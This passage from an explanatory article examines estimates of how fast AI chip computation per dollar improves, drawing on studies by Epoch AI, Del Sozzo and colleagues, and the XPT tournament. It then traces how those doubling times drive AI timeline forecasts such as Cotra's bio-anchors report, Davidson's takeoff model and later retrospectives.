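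Removing only these two chips is a crude correction. Google's older TPUs, also priced at procurement cost, stay in the data. They belong to a group of chips that offered better value than Nvidia's in early 2023 and took a larger share of spending then than in late 2025, so the group raises the early values in the series and makes the trend look slower. Counting only Nvidia's chips gives growth of about 48 percent a year, or about 35 percent using the GB300's 8-bit performance. The 49 percent figure therefore depends heavily on 4-bit arithmetic and is poor evidence that hardware progress has sped up since 2021. It measures growth in the amount of computation the average dollar bought for companies that own AI chips.

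### The study of Nvidia datacenter GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and every 1.67 years in FP32. These figures don't account for price and therefore don't support Epoch's 1.7 years. Launch prices rose by 14.8 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, by 40.8 percent a year in FP16 and 31.3 percent in FP32.

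The per-dollar rates cover 68 of the study's 102 GPUs because the researchers could not find reliable prices for the rest. They call a launch price for these products "more of a theoretical economic notion", since Nvidia typically doesn't announce prices for its high-end chips and large customers negotiate their own.

The study also treats tensor cores differently from Epoch's earlier work. The study's FP16 series uses FP32 speeds for GPUs from before 2016, then ordinary FP16 units, then tensor cores from 2017. Its FP32 series switches to tensor cores in 2020, when Nvidia introduced TF32. Epoch kept ordinary and tensor-core speeds in separate trends, and Del Sozzo and colleagues put Epoch's growth rate for performance per dollar at 30 percent a year for both FP16 and FP32. They prefer to combine the two kinds of unit because both take up space on the same chip, so a manufacturer can fit more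 of one by including less of the other.

Combining them is reasonable for measuring what buyers have gained, but it counts a one-time gain as part of the growth rate. An eightfold gain spread over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025 adds 0.05 OOMs a year, a third of the 0.149 OOMs a year that equals annual growth of 40.8 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at the same pace, because shorter formats and packages that join several chips may soon bring diminishing returns.

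The economist Martin Baily and colleagues used a method closer to that of "Trends in GPU Price-Performance" (2022). They combined gaming, workstation and datacenter GPUs by Nvidia and AMD and left out tensor cores. They found that the price of a unit of speed fell by about 24 percent a year, halving every 2.5 years. Counting ordinary FP32 speed across the whole market therefore still gave almost the same answer as in 2022.

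### Memory and communication

All these estimates use peak speed, which a chip can reach only if its memory supplies numbers quickly enough. The H100 performs up to 990 trillion FP16 operations a second, but its memory delivers 3.3 trillion bytes a second, or 1.65 trillion FP16 numbers. To keep the chip's tensor cores busy, a program must perform about 600 operations for every number it loads. Training can come much closer to this ratio than generating text for a single user, which takes only about two operations per weight loaded.

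Memory has also improved more slowly than speed. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) of machine-learning chips doubled about every 4 years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. At these rates, speed grows 20-fold in ten years and memory less than sixfold.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 3.4 years, helped by a faster but more expensive type of memory, but bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8 percent a year, doubling in about nine years. For programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory, hardware has therefore improved much more slowly than the trends in peak speed suggest. Shorter number formats also help these programs, because a number with half as many bits takes half as long to load. The 2026 estimate does not include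 this benefit.

Training large models also requires fast connections between chips. Google trained its PaLM language model on 6,144 chips, which had to exchange results throughout the run. The H100's dedicated links carry 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the standard connection inside a computer. A gaming card may be a poor choice for such a run even if it offers more FP32 speed per dollar.

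*Inference Performance Index* (Li, November 2026) proposed a measure of how well chips perform inference, or run trained models, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, also by Li, combined the index with chip sales. It found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit capacity therefore rose by about 77 percent. These figures describe total capacity and give no doubling time per dollar, but they suggest that peak speed understated how much chips improved for this kind of work.

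## What the doubling time does in AI timeline models

Many forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, rest on one comparison. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then looks for the year in which someone could afford it. The computation available in a given year is

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

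Spending is the budget for the largest training run. The algorithmic gain measures how much less computation is needed to reach the same performance than in a base year. Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and the algorithmic gain, so their growth rates in OOMs per year add up. A 2.5-year doubling time for FLOP per dollar therefore adds 0.12 OOMs a year to effective compute. How much that matters depends on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve.

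### The bio-anchors report

Cotra based her estimates of the computation needed on comparisons with biology, which Scott Alexander summarizes in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). The lowest estimate is 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs while a person grows up. The highest is 10⁴¹ FLOP, for all animal brains over the course of evolution. Three estimates in between, 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP, are for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. They differ in how much time passes before the network gets feedback on its performance at a task. Cotra weighted these and one other estimate by how plausible she found them.

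On the other side of the comparison, she assumed that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest training run would cost $1 billion. From then on, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, spending would double about every two years, and better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years. She capped FLOP per dollar at 10²⁴ and the cost of a training run at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

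Cotra expected that by 2040 a company would be willing to spend about $100 billion. FLOP per dollar would have doubled six times since 2025, to 2.6 × 10¹⁹, so the budget would buy 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves the computation required every three years from 2020, that would be equivalent to about 2.6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is well above the 10³⁰ estimate and about a quarter of the 10³³ estimate. If FLOP per dollar doubled every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, the total would be 3.3 times smaller, but combined growth in spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would make up the loss in about a year and a half.

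Cotra chose a doubling time of 2.5 years in 2020 even though she thought the price of computation had recently been halving only every 3 to 4 years. Hadshar quotes her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra considered the recent trend more informative than older data, and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change of hardware, so she did not want to extrapolate the growth of 2008 to 2018 over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a big improvement on its predecessor, the V100. She called the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the numbers in her report.

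Two years later, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated a doubling time of 2.46 years, which supported Cotra's number, though not quite her reasoning. She expected progress to speed up again after a slow decade, but their figure was an average over a period that included that decade.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is more speculative. It is 2.5 million times the 2025 value, or a little over 21 doublings. At a steady 2.5 years each, these would take until the late 2070s, though in the model growth slows as it approaches the limit. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, adds up the improvements Cotra could foresee, such as more efficient chip designs and longer product cycles that spread out research costs. Together they give about a 144-fold improvement over 20 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Reaching the ceiling would therefore take more than four further orders of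 magnitude from advances she could not specify, possibly including optical computing.

Cotra's starting value also turned out to be too low. In 2022 she raised it almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100 she had used, large companies paid only a half to a third of the rental price, and programs had begun to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. At a 2.5-year doubling time, hardware takes eight years to improve almost tenfold, so a forecast with the right growth rate can still be years off if its starting value is wrong.

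### Forecasts with slower hardware progress

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn changed several of Cotra's inputs. He used a doubling time of 2.8 years in his best-guess version of the model and 3 years for his personal view, because he expected GPU price-performance to improve more slowly in future. This was his only change that lengthened timelines. His best guess put the median date when someone could train transformative AI at 2036, compared with 2052 for Cotra's inputs.

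The change in the hardware assumption had little effect on that result. From 2025 to 2036, FLOP per dollar grows 21-fold if the doubling time is 2.5 years and 15-fold if it is 2.8 years. Hobbhahn had also cut the computing speed a transformative model would need from ten times the brain's speed to about a third of the brain's speed, a 32-fold reduction, and assumed that algorithms would improve roughly twice as fast. In December 2023 he wrote that he had probably been wrong about hardware, because his argument relied on FP32.

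A larger disagreement came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | XPT superforecasters, median |
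|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

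With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar attributes most of the change to the price of computation and the growth of spending, and more of it to spending. This is consistent with a simple calculation. Over 25 years, computation becomes about 1,000 times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, and about 70 times cheaper if it halves every 4.1 years, a 15-fold difference. The difference in spending by 2050 is more than 1,500-fold. Cotra's spending would have reached its limit, about $500 billion if GDP grows 3 percent a year, while the superforecasters' would be about $300 million.

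The figure of 4.1 years is weak evidence about hardware. The tournament asked for the lowest retail price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor, so participants had no reason to count gains specific to machine learning, which Cotra included. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table. By 2023 the best estimate of current FLOP per dollar lay outside the superforecasters' 90 percent interval for 2024. Hadshar calculated the 4.1-year halving time from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so an error in the 2024 forecast directly affects it.

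With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance that training transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by then at 3.75 percent, so the model's output does not represent what they believed.

### When transistors stop shrinking

The doubling time stays constant only if engineers keep finding improvements of the same size. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (December 2022), Epoch AI estimated when the main source of these improvements would run out. Two features, the number of cores and the size of the transistors, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in GPU speed (on a logarithmic scale). Epoch projected both forward until they reached a limit. Transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometers, close to the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still fit more cores on a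 chip by giving each core fewer transistors, but only up to a point.

The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Epoch expected the fastest GPUs to stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32. Nvidia's H100 already reaches about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so by that forecast the fastest GPUs would peak at 1.4 to 14 times its speed.

Epoch converted this ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. But a chip that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² FLOP, so the conversion appears to leave out the chip's price. If a chip costs $5,000, the ceiling is 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, about five orders of magnitude below Cotra's. Tensor cores with shorter number formats would close one or two orders of magnitude of that gap. Closing the rest would require much cheaper chips, longer use, or technologies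 that Epoch deliberately left out, such as stacking circuits in three dimensions. For forecasts of the 2050s and later, the gap between the two ceilings matters far more than whether the doubling time is 2.5 or 2.1 years.

In 2023 Epoch AI used these projections in a timeline model based on its "Direct Approach", which estimates the computation required from how language models improve with scale. The model uses the projected speed of the fastest GPUs, which doubles every 2.69 years until it reaches the limits, rather than the 2.46-year trend. It then adds gains from specializing chips for AI, with a median of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, until they reach 250-fold. Together the two trends double speed about every 1.4 years.

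The model then multiplies speed by the chip's working life and divides by a fixed price of $5,000. This is far less than an H100 cost in 2023. Epoch chose it so that the model would give 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that year, which it considered realistic for large training runs. The working life in years is

lifetime = 1.2 / (r + 0.1)

where r is that year's growth in speed. At 30 percent growth, owners replace a chip after 3 years, and if growth stops they keep it for 12. (The formula in the model's appendix uses the growth factor, 1.3, where it should use the rate, 0.3, and would give less than a year.) FLOP per dollar can therefore rise fourfold as progress comes to a halt, simply because old chips stay competitive. That is worth five years of progress at a 2.5-year doubling time, although the formula leaves out electricity and repairs, which cost more the longer a chip runs.

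The default settings gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. In about half of the simulations, then, the computation became affordable before the median date at which GPUs hit their first physical limit, so the limits mostly affect the later half of the distribution.

### Hardware progress that responds to investment

Both Cotra's model and the Direct Approach set the pace of hardware progress in advance. In Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the pace depends on how much money, labor and computation go into chip research. As AI systems learn to do more of that research themselves, hardware improves faster, and so do algorithms. The doubling time becomes a result of the model, and a measured trend can only help to calibrate it. (Epoch programmed the model, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu gave Davidson feedback.)

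John Crox updated the model in 2025 with Epoch's newer measurements. He adjusted the inputs to chip research to match price-performance growth of 35 to 60 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.5 to 2.3 years. The bigger change was in total effective compute, which had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings. The new growth rates moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the work of AI research, which implied a much lower requirement for full automation. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. He summarized his results as "around 2030".

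In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander used Crox's comparison to judge the older forecasts. He found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were close. Her large error was in algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Physical computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold, for a combined rate of about 10.7-fold. Alexander gives Cotra's expected combined rate as 3.6-fold, which may be too high, since her inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6.

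Over six years, Cotra's error on algorithmic progress compounds to a factor of 150. Replacing her 2.5-year doubling time with Epoch's 2026 estimate of 1.7 years would raise forecast FLOP per dollar by a factor of two over the same period. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Alexander judged her hardware forecast a success by comparing yearly growth rates, but by her own revision, her starting level was nearly ten times too low.

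### When the doubling time matters most

If only price-performance were improving, the time needed for a given gain in compute would depend almost entirely on the doubling time. A 1,000-fold gain takes ten doublings, or 25 years at 2.5 years each and 17 years at 1.7. When spending grows and algorithms improve as well, the same difference in doubling time changes the total very little. The table shows how long a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute would take at each doubling time, using price-performance growth factors of 1.32 and 1.49 a year.

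| What else is growing | Years at a 2.5-year doubling time | Years at a 1.7-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at recent rates (10.7-fold a year in total) | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Algorithms, 3-fold a year; spending flat | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Algorithms, 1.3-fold a year; spending flat | 17 | 14 |
| Nothing else | 33 | 23 |

At recent rates, faster hardware saves about two months. It saves three years if spending stops growing and algorithms slow to the pace Cotra expected, and ten years if algorithms stop improving too. (The calculation holds the length of training runs constant in the last three cases.)

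Spending on training cannot outgrow the economy forever. In Cotra's model, it reaches 1 percent of GDP in the 2040s and then grows by only 3 percent a year, which adds 0.013 orders of magnitude of computation annually. Price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years adds nine times as much. Algorithmic progress also has a limit in her model, so timelines based on the highest estimates of the computation needed depend heavily on hardware continuing to improve for decades.

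On this basis, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that AI now seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption mattered little. His reply works if the computing power required is low enough to reach while spending is still rising, but if it is several orders of magnitude higher, nostalgebraist's objection applies again.

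The doubling time might also change when spending levels off. Revenue from chips pays for research into better ones, so flat sales would probably slow hardware progress, as in Davidson's model. Weaker demand could also force chipmakers to accept lower profits, which would make computation cheaper for a while. If margins account for 60 percent of the cost of a training system, removing them would raise FLOP per dollar 2.5-fold. That one-time gain would equal a little over three years of progress at a 2.5-year doubling time, but slower research would reduce progress every year.
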